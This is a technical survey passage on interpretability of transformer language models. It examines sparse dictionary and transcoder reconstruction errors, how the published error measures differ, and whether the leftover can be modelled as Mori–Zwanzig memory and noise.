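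*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a layer update in which attention brings in information from other positions before the MLP step. The state that determines the next layer is therefore the activations at all positions together, since those at one position are generally not enough. For a text of 256 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token, the full state has 589,824 entries.

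A description that keeps all 2,304 numbers at one position therefore still has unresolved variables. In most language models, attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the chosen position cannot affect the earlier positions that influence it. As in the two-variable example, this one-way coupling produces noise but no feedback memory. Memory can still arise from correlations, because the activations at one word carry information about the words around it.

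A wide layer can be far from linear even when each of its weights is small. Under the same assumptions, but with 2,304 activations instead of 20, weights of ±0.1 would typically give a sum of about 2.8, where tanh is almost flat. To keep the layer nearly linear, a limit would have to apply to the combined effect of the weights, and ordinary training does not impose Venturi and Li's limit. Transformers also have other sources of nonlinearity, including attention.

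### How far a linear map carries information

Two studies that don't use the Mori–Zwanzig formalism measure how much of a language model's activity passes linearly from layer to layer. Their results help to show how much of that activity a Markovian term could account for.

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted linear maps from the residual stream at one layer to the stream at the same position several layers later. They used Gemma 2 2B, a language model with a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and fitted a separate map for each distance between layers. They checked how well the maps predicted the later stream along the directions of individual features from a sparse dictionary.

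For layer 10, maps from one or four layers earlier explained more than 95% of the variance in many features. Predictions were worse over longer distances, and generally worse for layer 20 even over short ones. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers mostly add information, while later layers delete old content to make room for new features.

They also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in linear transport to layer 10:

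| Layers crossed | Estimated dimensions, out of 2,304 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 |
| 7 | 1,453 |
| 10 | 1,291 |

The estimate depends on how evenly predictability is spread across directions, not on how strong it is. A map that explained just 10% of the variance in every direction would give the full 2,304. These figures therefore do not mean that a linear map preserves more than half the stream across ten layers.

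Another test replaced the stream with the map's prediction at 5 of 256 positions and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When the map spanned ten layers, the increase was 7.1% of the increase caused by setting the same vectors to zero. When it spanned fewer than five layers, the figure was under 1.2%. The linear prediction therefore retains much of the information the model uses to predict text, although setting vectors to zero is a lenient baseline.

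A linear prediction may be poor because the layers transform information nonlinearly at the same position, or because attention brings in information from other positions. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that using only one position may miss the second effect. In Mori–Zwanzig terms, the remainder could come from too simple a projection or from unresolved variables, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

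Noise alone would make accuracy fall with distance, so the fall is not evidence of memory either. A more direct test, similar to the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, would compare the map fitted across ten layers with the product of ten one-layer maps. A difference would be a sign of memory.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, studied small changes to the residual stream in GPT-2 models, using prompts about capital cities. Their linear approximation applies around one input, while Szablewski and Masiak fitted one map to many inputs. A network can respond almost linearly to small changes even if no single linear map works for all inputs.

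At one site in the model, the relative departure from linearity mostly stayed below 20% over the range tested, but larger changes produced stronger nonlinear effects. A change at one position affected that position most and also spread to later ones. Between adjacent layers, most entries of the stream mainly affected the same entry in the next layer, as expected when each layer adds its output to the stream.

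Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also tested whether a response can be passed on through an intermediate layer. They changed the stream at an early layer, took the resulting change at an intermediate layer and inserted it into a fresh run. The later responses agreed best for moderate changes and less well for large ones.

This result supports approximate linearity, but it does not show that a reduced description would have no memory. The inserted change covered all positions, and the full set of activations determines everything that follows. The later responses would therefore match for an exact change of any size. The test is informative only when it uses a linear estimate of the intermediate change, and the error then measures nonlinearity. Inserting the exact change at only one position would instead show how much the later response depends on the other positions.

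## What sparse dictionaries and replacement models leave unexplained

The linear maps in Szablewski and Masiak's experiment kept all 2,304 numbers at each position. A sparse dictionary keeps far less, often a few dozen active features out of many thousands, and computes from them an approximation ĥ to the true activation or layer output h. The reconstruction error is

e = h − ĥ.

Researchers sometimes call the error "dark matter" and quote a single percentage for it, but the published percentages measure different things.

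### Three measures of the error

The fraction of variance unexplained compares the error with the spread of the vectors about their mean h̄:

U = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always returns the mean.

A second kind of measure concerns the network's output. Researchers put ĥ in place of h, run the remaining layers and compare the new predictions with the original ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Another common choice is the loss recovered,

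1 − (C(ĥ) − C(h)) / (C(0) − C(h)),

where C is the average loss in predicting the next token, and C(0) is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and reaches 12 with zeros. The loss recovered is then 98%, although perplexity, which is e^C, has risen by 22%. Some studies replace the activation with its mean instead of zeros, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that the two kinds of score are not comparable.

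The same damage can look much larger by other measures. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a result from Gao and colleagues (2024), who used a dictionary of 16 million features. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The third measure comes from attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt, and its edges show how strongly each input token, active feature or error node directly affects later features and the output. The replacement score is the share of weighted paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. The remaining paths pass through errors that nobody has interpreted.

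These measures can disagree. Suppose h has two independent entries with variances 99 and 1, and the network uses only the second. A dictionary that reproduces the first entry and replaces the second with its mean leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained, but it removes all the information the network uses. A dictionary that does the reverse leaves 99% unexplained and doesn't change the network's output. Attribution can differ from both measures. If features add 10 to an output score while two error nodes add +5 and −5, removing the errors leaves the score unchanged, even though half of the total absolute influence passed through them.

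The survey collects these published values:

| Quantity | Model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At most 35% |
| Variance unexplained | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317), for N features |
| Path influence through error nodes | An 18-layer model with 10 million features | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters |

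The last row reflects the researchers' own judgement of their attribution graphs. According to the formula for Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary with 16,384 features leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one 64 times wider leaves 22%. The constant 0.186 is extrapolated to infinite width, so it does not prove that some of the error is irreducible.

Low unexplained variance does not show that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in 2026 on artificial data with 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 features. Two common types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close match among the learned ones. A third type recovered 99.9% of the true directions, so the outcome depends heavily on the training method.

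### When one direction dominates the variance

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations stretch the data along a single direction, the first principal component. If this direction accounts for a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U_c.

Here U₁ is the unexplained fraction of the variance along the dominant direction, and U_c is the unexplained fraction of all the other variance, which Delisle and Tan (2026) call the content variance in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and U_c is about U/(1 − w).

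Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries with 14,336 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. These dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the content variance. With w at about 0.9989, the usual total-variance figure understated the content error by a factor of about 890. Across the models they tested, the dictionaries missed between 12% and 33% of the content variance.

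The dominant direction also uses up the limited number of active features. At tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed partly along it. Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. The content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The new reconstructions also did up to 44% less damage to the models' predictions. This suggests that the networks use some of the content the original dictionaries missed, although restoring the dominant direction exactly may also have reduced the damage.

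The problem affects some public dictionaries much more than others. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large collections of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the content error is typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error. The ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Researchers who report a percentage should therefore state which tokens it covers and whether they rescaled the activations.

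### How much of the error a linear map can predict

A dictionary computes ĥ from h, so h completely determines the error e, and a sufficiently flexible regression on h could predict e exactly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of e a linear map from h could predict in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

Testing whether a linear map can recover the error from the activation h helps to distinguish two sources of error. Suppose all feature directions are perpendicular. If a dictionary reproduces some features perfectly but lacks the others, the error is the part of h along the missing directions, and a linear map recovers it exactly. If the dictionary has every feature but sets weak ones to zero, the error for each feature equals the feature's strength below some threshold and zero above it, which is not a linear function. Real features overlap, so the distinction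 is less clean in practice.

Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, so massive activations should have had little effect on their results. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the linear maps on 150,000 and tested them on the rest. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. They explained less for dictionaries with more features or more active features. A separate linear fit explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

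Engels and colleagues summarise the first result as about half of the error vector but, as the survey points out, their score averages the fit over the vector's entries without weighting them by variance. If two entries have variances of 100 and 1, and the map explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second, the average is 50%, even though the map explains only 11% of the total variance.

Systematic shrinkage does not explain most of the linear map's success. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the true vectors. If the map were only correcting for this, the predicted error would point along h, but its cosine similarity with h was only about 0.5.

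Engels and colleagues subtract the linear prediction from e and call the remainder the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation variance as the dictionaries grew, and only the linear part of e shrank. Larger dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

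Engels and colleagues tested whether missing features could account for each part of the error by training a new dictionary on each. They started from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The dictionary trained on the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, while the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. Features learned from the linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable in an automated test. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, so they only weakly support the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

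Dense activity may also cause persistent error, because a sparse dictionary approximates it poorly. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell towards a constant as the dictionary widened, and that the part above the constant followed a power law in the width. The exponent was about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small and about −0.04 for Gaussian random data of the same dimension. Making a dictionary 64 times wider would shrink that part of the error by about 66% for GPT-2 small but only 15% for the random data. If activations contain a dense component that resembles the random data, adding features would do little to capture it. Nobody has isolated such a component in a trained model.

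#### Reducing the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. In the first, they kept the learned directions and used a search procedure to choose the active features for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

The second used information from earlier in the network. Engels and colleagues used linear maps to predict the dictionary's error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from dictionary reconstructions of the preceding residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. The maps explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

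The reconstruction ĥ at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is partly an artefact because the nonlinear error contains ĥ by definition: it is h − ĥ minus a linear function of h.

#### Dictionaries for one kind of text

O'Neill and colleagues reduced the error by training dictionaries on a narrower range of text. The training data was about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, and the dictionaries were trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At the same number of active features, they explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's dictionaries. In Gemma 2 9B, a linear map also predicted less of their error. O'Neill and colleagues infer that a general dictionary uses its features for common patterns and leaves out specialised medical ones, which remain in its error as linear structure.

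They report less favourable results for the nonlinear error. After the linear correction was added, the medical dictionaries left more variance unexplained than Gemma Scope's did. This is measured as a share of the activation's total variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear remainder itself was larger. A medical dictionary captured more than a Gemma Scope dictionary when each was used alone, but Gemma Scope with a fitted linear correction captured more than either dictionary alone. The medical dictionary may still be more useful for interpretation, because its features have descriptions such as "taste sensations", which a dense linear correction lacks. The comparison covers only the kind of text on which the medical dictionaries were trained.

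### Whether the error acts like random noise

If reconstruction errors resembled random noise, replacing h with ĥ would raise the model's loss about as much as adding a random vector of the same length as the error. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 and found that the reconstructions raised the loss more, so he called the errors pathological. Later that year, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and then Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, repeated the comparison with a different baseline, moving the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. According to Engels and colleagues, who describe this exchange, the reconstructions did not raise the loss more than this baseline did.

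High-dimensional geometry helps explain why the baseline matters. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, so in 2,304 dimensions only about 4% of its squared length lies in any given set of 100 perpendicular directions. If real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and later layers respond mainly to those, most of a random vector has little effect. The difference between two real activations, like much of the reconstruction error, lies along directions in which activations vary. On this evidence, a reconstruction error does about as much harm as an equally large step towards another ordinary activation.

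Engels and colleagues later added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error therefore contributes to the lost accuracy, even though a linear map cannot predict it.

The proportion holds for large mixtures of directions, but individual directions can have very different effects. The survey describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on vectors that represent concepts. They separated out the component most closely related to producing particular words, which typically carried 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. Swapping this component for another concept's put that second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much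 larger remainder. The experiment used proprietary models, and the survey found no independent replication.

A dictionary can also use many features for a direction that barely affects the network's output, because variance determines the usual training objective. In a study by Braun and colleagues (2024), the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features for it, while a dictionary trained to preserve the network's output used two.

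The size of the errors is predictable from the activation, so the errors also differ from white noise, in which each error would be an independent draw of fixed strength.

### What error nodes restore

An error node adds the error e recorded on one input back to ĥ as a fixed contribution, which restores h exactly. Samuel Marks and colleagues used error nodes in circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, and Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used them in replacement models made from transcoders.

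The replacement model therefore matches the original network automatically, even when its approximation is wrong. Suppose a layer computes y = x², and a transcoder approximates it by 2x. At x = 3 the true output is 9 and the approximation is 6, so the error node adds 3. If a researcher changes x to 4, the true output becomes 16, but the replacement model gives 8 + 3 = 11. The error node corrects the output at x = 3 but not the slope, which is 6 for the layer and 2 for the transcoder.

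A replacement model of this kind also copies other quantities from the original run. The transcoder graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant. With these fixed, the graph gives the exact direct effect of one feature on another. It does not explain why attention connected particular words, and the effects it gives may change if an intervention alters the attention pattern.

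Interventions on the original network are a stronger test. In the same study, some features of the Qwen-3 models represented a word the model was about to use, such as "accountant", and influenced the choice between "a" and "an" before that word. Turning these features off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve performance. Such tests support the role attributed to particular features, even if error nodes carry much of the remaining influence.

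#### Removing them

Removing the error nodes shows how much the features can do by themselves. Marks and colleagues found that removing residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and capped the performance its circuits could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This is probably because the residual stream carries the accumulated results of all earlier layers, so an error there can corrupt any of them, while an error in one MLP's output affects only that layer's new contribution.

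Errors also accumulate along a path through several layers. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared ordinary transcoders with dictionaries whose features can write directly to several later layers. The table gives the completeness scores, which concern individual edges, and the replacement scores, which concern whole paths.

| | Ordinary transcoders | Features that write to several layers |
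|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The survey suggests that shorter paths raise the replacement score because they have fewer chances to pass through an error node. A rough calculation supports this. If each step avoids an error node with a probability equal to the completeness score, a whole path avoids them with probability 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 in the first case and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 in the second. Shortening the paths alone would give 0.78^2.3 ≈ 0.56, so most of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths rather than from a better approximation at each step.

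### Matching the output with a worse reconstruction

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether a replacement model needs accurate reconstructions to reproduce a network's behaviour. They compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, the intermediate values from which it computes its output. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer. At each token they kept only the most active neurons, typically around 50, and set the rest to zero.

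With this pruning alone, the unexplained fraction of variance exceeded 1, which is worse than always returning the mean output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then fitted a linear map to correct the pruned output in each layer. The map changes the direction of each neuron's contribution to the output without increasing the number of active neurons. With this correction, the replacement model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than the transcoders' predictions did, but its reconstruction error was still substantially higher than theirs. They found the same pattern in the other models they tested.

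The comparison favours the neurons because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to match the original model's predictions but did not give the transcoders a similar correction. The same training might have improved the transcoders too, so the result does not establish that neurons are the better starting point.

A second comparison avoids this problem because it involves only neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a linear connection from the layer's input to its corrected output and kept the same training objective. The reconstruction error fell below that of the transcoders, but the KL divergence did not improve. The extra variation captured by the better reconstruction had no measurable effect on the model's predictions.

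The attribution measure gave a different ranking again. At 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. A researcher could therefore prefer transcoders for reconstruction, corrected neurons for reproducing predictions, and either for attribution, depending on the transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input, which matters for interventions. A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 means that they are proportional. As in the example of x² and 2x, an error node would correct the transcoder's output on a given input but not its responses to small changes.

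Nearly all the similarity came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron. These features alone gave a similarity of about 0.3, and the others alone about 0.05. The other features were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

The remaining features may still be useful for describing what a text contains. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network itself represents such features or the transcoder learns them only because they help with reconstruction.

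## Whether the leftover can be modelled as memory and noise

No published work appears to apply the Mori–Zwanzig formalism to the errors of sparse dictionaries or replacement models. Venturi and Li treat layers as time steps but use no dictionaries. *Mori-Zwanzig latent space Koopman closure for nonlinear autoencoder* (2023) adds memory terms to the compressed variables of an autoencoder and learns the kernels by regression, but does not study language models. It is therefore not established that reconstruction errors can be treated as memory and noise. The argument that they can needs four premises: a dictionary defines a projection, memory across layers is short or simple, the noise has a stable distribution, and the memory kernel is simpler than the network.

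### A three-layer example

Suppose that each layer of a small network applies

x₊ = 0.9x + 0.3y,

y₊ = 0.4x + 0.5y,

where the plus sign marks the value in the next layer. Here x is the strength of a feature in the dictionary, and y is the leftover that the dictionary misses. Both start at 1, and after three layers x is 1.494.

Eliminating y, as in the earlier two-variable example, gives

xₙ₊₁ = 0.9xₙ + 0.12xₙ₋₁ + 0.06xₙ₋₂ + … + 0.3(0.5)ⁿ y₀.

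The weight 0.12 is 0.4 (the effect of x on y) times 0.3 (the effect of y on x). It halves with each further layer back because y keeps half its value from one layer to the next. The last term is the noise. The table compares several reduced descriptions with the original network.

| Description | x after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 3 if x starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
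| y dropped | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 1.458 |
| With memory | 0.900 | 0.930 | 1.005 | 2.010 |
| With memory and noise | 1.200 | 1.350 | 1.494 | 2.499 |
| With error nodes recorded at x = 1 | 1.200 | 1.350 | 1.494 | 2.223 |
| Original network | 1.200 | 1.350 | 1.494 | 2.499 |

Dropping y gives 0.729, and adding memory raises this to 1.005. The noise term adds the remaining 0.489, which someone who knows only x cannot calculate.

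An error node inserts the true value of y at each layer, so it reproduces 1.494 exactly. At the third layer it inserts 0.93, of which 0.68 came from x in earlier layers and 0.25 from the starting value of y, but the node doesn't separate these two contributions.

The difference matters when a researcher changes the feature. If x starts at 2 instead of 1, the final value rises by 1.005. Fixed error nodes predict a rise of only 0.729 because they hold y at its old values. The equation with memory includes y's response, so it predicts the full rise. A memory model could predict the effects of interventions that error nodes get wrong.

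### Whether a dictionary defines a projection

Applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, but a dictionary's encoder and decoder need not have this property. For example, suppose two feature directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.6, and the encoder measures each feature by its dot product with the activation. For a unit-length activation along direction 1, the encoder gives strengths of 1 and 0.6. Encoding the reconstruction gives 1.36 and 1.2 instead. Training can reduce this effect but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

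The formalism can be applied even if the encoder is not a projection. The encoder can define the resolved variables, which are the feature activations f, and the projection is then the conditional expectation given f. This conditional expectation is a projection for any encoder.

With this choice, the leftover is h − E[h | f], the part of an activation h that the projection misses, rather than the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. The two differ by E[e | f], the average error for a given set of features. For example, if the decoder always returns 0.9 of a feature's true average strength, the missing tenth depends only on the present features, so it belongs to the Markovian term and is neither memory nor noise.

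The conditional expectation is also hard to estimate. Fifty active features give 50 numbers about an activation with 2,304 entries, and the same combination of values will almost never occur twice in a body of text, so a researcher has to estimate the average by regression. If the regression is too simple, the part of the error that it fails to predict can look like memory, as it did for x′ = −x³ with a linear projection.

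This premise therefore holds in principle for the feature activations, but not automatically for the published reconstruction errors. The projection must also differ between layers, because each layer has its own dictionary.

### Whether memory across layers is short or simple

Residual connections can preserve what a dictionary misses, and a network with 26 layers may be too shallow for the resulting memory to fade.

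Experience with molecules suggests that whether the leftover can be modelled as memory and noise depends on the resolved variables. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) notes that traditional analyses often project onto only a few variables, which makes it hard to capture all the slow motion and obtain an accurate kernel. With a richer set of functions, the memory decays quickly and a few memory terms are enough. Most of the correction comes from the first term, which was sufficient by itself in a study of two insulin molecules separating.

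A dictionary with thousands of features resembles such a rich set, but it is trained to reconstruct one layer accurately, not specifically to capture the information that persists across layers, which corresponds to slow motion in a molecule. If successive dictionaries miss the same persistent information, the missed information can produce a long memory.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used this persistence to train dictionaries for several layers. They first fitted a map, linear apart from a constant, from an earlier layer's activation to a later one's. They then trained the later dictionary only on what the map failed to predict. If A is the matrix of the map, c its constant and r̂ the dictionary's approximation of the remainder, the later reconstruction is

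ĥ_later = Aĥ_earlier + c + r̂.

Subtracting this from the true activation shows what happens to the errors:

e_later = Ae_earlier + (r − r̂).

The earlier error therefore persists in the later reconstruction, unless A shrinks it, and the new dictionary adds its own error.

Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with dictionaries of 65,536 features each. Their method explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary dictionaries, but it preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level when each dictionary received the original activations. When later dictionaries received activations altered by earlier replacements, their method did better with 160 or 320 active features, but ordinary dictionaries did better with very few. In Gemma 2 9B, the loss in this harder setting rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with their method and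 by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary dictionaries.

They also compared the damage from replacing all the layers at once with the sum of the damage from replacing each layer separately. For ordinary dictionaries in Pythia, the joint damage was much smaller than the sum, especially with few active features. This may be because dictionaries at different layers lose some of the same information, so the sum counts that loss more than once. For new dictionaries with at least 80 active features, the joint damage was much closer to the sum.

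These results support a strong, partly linear connection between layers, but they don't measure Mori–Zwanzig memory. The fitted map uses the full earlier activation, including the part the earlier dictionary misses. The later dictionary also takes the present activation as input. The experiment therefore cannot separate what earlier features add from what the present features already provide.

### Rare inputs and the distribution of the noise

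A physicist who replaces the noise term with a random process usually assumes that its statistics will stay the same in future runs. This assumption is less justified for the layers of a network. Each layer transforms activations differently, so their distribution generally changes from layer to layer, and the usual fluctuation–dissipation relation cannot give the strength of the noise. A projection that changes with the layer gives a relation with a separate noise for each starting layer, but a researcher still has to measure the activation distributions.

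Researchers commonly fit the memory and noise terms from data. *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks* (2026) replaces the unknown memory operators with learned regression functions and treats the residual errors from training as the noise. Dictionary errors could be modelled the same way if the random vectors had realistic directions as well as realistic lengths. Gurnee's comparison and its follow-ups show why directions matter.

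Even on ordinary sentences, an average can hide very different cases. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary investigation, tested a circuit of about 1,000 features and error nodes in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The investigation replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The average score was 0.833, but prompts on which the model was unsure had distorted it. On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model was confident, the average was 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so a bell-shaped noise distribution centred on the average would describe neither group well.

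Rare inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose a model behaves dangerously after a phrase that affects one activation in a million. A random sample of 150,000 activations has an 86% chance of containing no such case, and a single case would barely change the fitted variance. The noise model could then describe ordinary text accurately but miss the dangerous behaviour. An attacker could also choose to use the phrase, and its frequency in ordinary text would then not predict its frequency in use.

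This objection matters most for ruling out hidden behaviour, and less for predicting typical outputs or estimating how much uncertainty a reduced description leaves. A noise model could also help flag inputs whose errors fall outside the usual range. But harmless text on an unfamiliar subject may also have unusual errors, and a dangerous input may have an error of ordinary size that points in a rarely used direction.

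A bound on the noise would be more useful than a distribution for ruling out behaviour. In the three-layer example, if y₀ is never larger than 2 in size, the noise cannot change the final x by more than 0.98 on any input, however often each value of y₀ occurs. But in a large nonlinear network, a bound that covers every possible leftover may be too wide to rule out anything of interest.

### Whether the kernel is simpler than the network

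An exact memory term can contain everything the network computes using information the dictionary misses. For example, if a dictionary has no features for the intermediate steps of an addition, the memory term may have to perform the addition, and moving that computation into a kernel would not explain how the network adds.

Even a linear kernel can be very large. With 16,384 features per layer, a full table of connections between two layers has about 268 million entries. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which make 325 pairs of earlier and later layers. The tables for all these pairs would have about 87 billion entries, while the model itself has fewer than 3 billion parameters.

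Sparsity reduces the number of connections to consider on any one input. If 50 features are active in each layer, each pair of layers has 2,500 possible connections between active features, or about 810,000 across all pairs. Many of these may be negligible. But different inputs activate different features, so a short description of what the network does on one input does not guarantee a short description of the whole network.

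Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of features on a model's output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed different subsets of them, and predicted the output from the sum of the features' individual effects. In Mistral-7B, on a test of subject–verb agreement, this sum left a median of 2.2% of the output's variation unexplained. The figure rose to 12.0% when they replaced the features with randomly rotated directions that spanned the same space and had the same total.

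Some features also reinforced or suppressed one another. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996 across 18 combinations of model and task. In a test that combined several features to steer the model on difficult exam questions, the pairwise terms raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

These results suggest that a kernel might need only simple terms and a few interactions, but Ma and colleagues fitted a new description for each prompt. With 16 features, the pairwise version has 137 coefficients, which they estimated from 256 subsets. They also kept the reconstruction error fixed at its original value, as an error node would. Their experiment therefore supports simple effects on individual inputs, but it does not show that one simple kernel works across inputs or that such a kernel predicts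 how the error responds when the features change.

### Testing for memory with regression

Predicting the error from the full activation proves little, because the activation completely determines the error. A test for memory has to restrict the regression to the resolved variables. It should first predict the error from the present layer's features, then add the features of earlier layers and measure how much the prediction improves.

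The three-layer example shows why the order matters. Suppose x₀ and y₀ are independent, with mean zero and unit variance, and consider the leftover y₂ after two layers.

| Variables used to predict y₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| x₂ and y₂, the full activation | 100% |
| x₁ only | 93.3% |
| x₂ only | 97.5% |
| x₂, then x₁ | 100% |

x₂ alone predicts 97.5% of the leftover, so adding x₁ from the earlier layer contributes only 2.5 percentage points. A researcher who used only x₁ might wrongly attribute 93.3% of the leftover to memory. The 97.5/2.5 split differs from the one in the previous table because it uses the correlation between x and y that has developed by layer 2, whereas the earlier split was calculated with y uncorrelated with x at the start. No noise remains because two readings of x are enough to determine two unknown starting values. A real network has so many hidden quantities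 that some noise would probably remain.

In the closest existing test, Engels and colleagues used regressions to predict a small share of a dictionary's error from the reconstructions of earlier components. But they did not first remove what the present features could predict, so some or all of that share may be Markovian.

The fit to the present features would also have to be flexible enough to capture nonlinear relationships, because otherwise earlier features may merely compensate for a poor fit. The regression would have to include relevant features at other positions in the text, because leaving them out would make predictable error look like noise.

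*What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a case that might contain memory. In the circuit for subject–verb agreement, early features represent whether the subject is singular or plural. At layer 16, attention moves this information to a later word. At layer 17, an important error node directly affects a layer-18 feature for plural subjects. If a regression predicts this error better from the early and layer-17 features together than from the layer-17 features alone, the error is partly memory, but nobody has reported such a regression.

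The same investigation found that removing the residual-stream error nodes destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a small group of features in the middle to late layers repaired it completely. For this task, the errors therefore seem to matter mainly through their effect on later features. The investigators suggest that the errors contain intermediate forms of features spread across several layers, but they could not complete a planned test of this.

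### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders come closest to adding explicit memory terms to a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* used them to build a replacement model of an 18-layer language model. As Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, such a transcoder reads the input of each MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. If zₖ lists the features at layer k, the predicted output at layer n is, apart from a constant,

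W₍ₙ,ₙ₎zₙ + W₍ₙ,ₙ₋₁₎zₙ₋₁ + … + W₍ₙ,₁₎z₁.

The first term uses the present features. The other terms have the form of a linear memory, with a separate weight matrix for each pair of layers.

However, the training fits all the matrices together, whereas the Mori–Zwanzig split assigns to memory only what the present features cannot explain. Suppose that a feature a in layer 1 activates a feature b in layer 2, which then determines the output of layer 3. A cross-layer transcoder can connect a directly to the output and omit b, a real step in the computation. This gives the same output with fewer active features, so a penalty on active features favours it. The effect of a on the output then looks like memory, even though b could have explained it.

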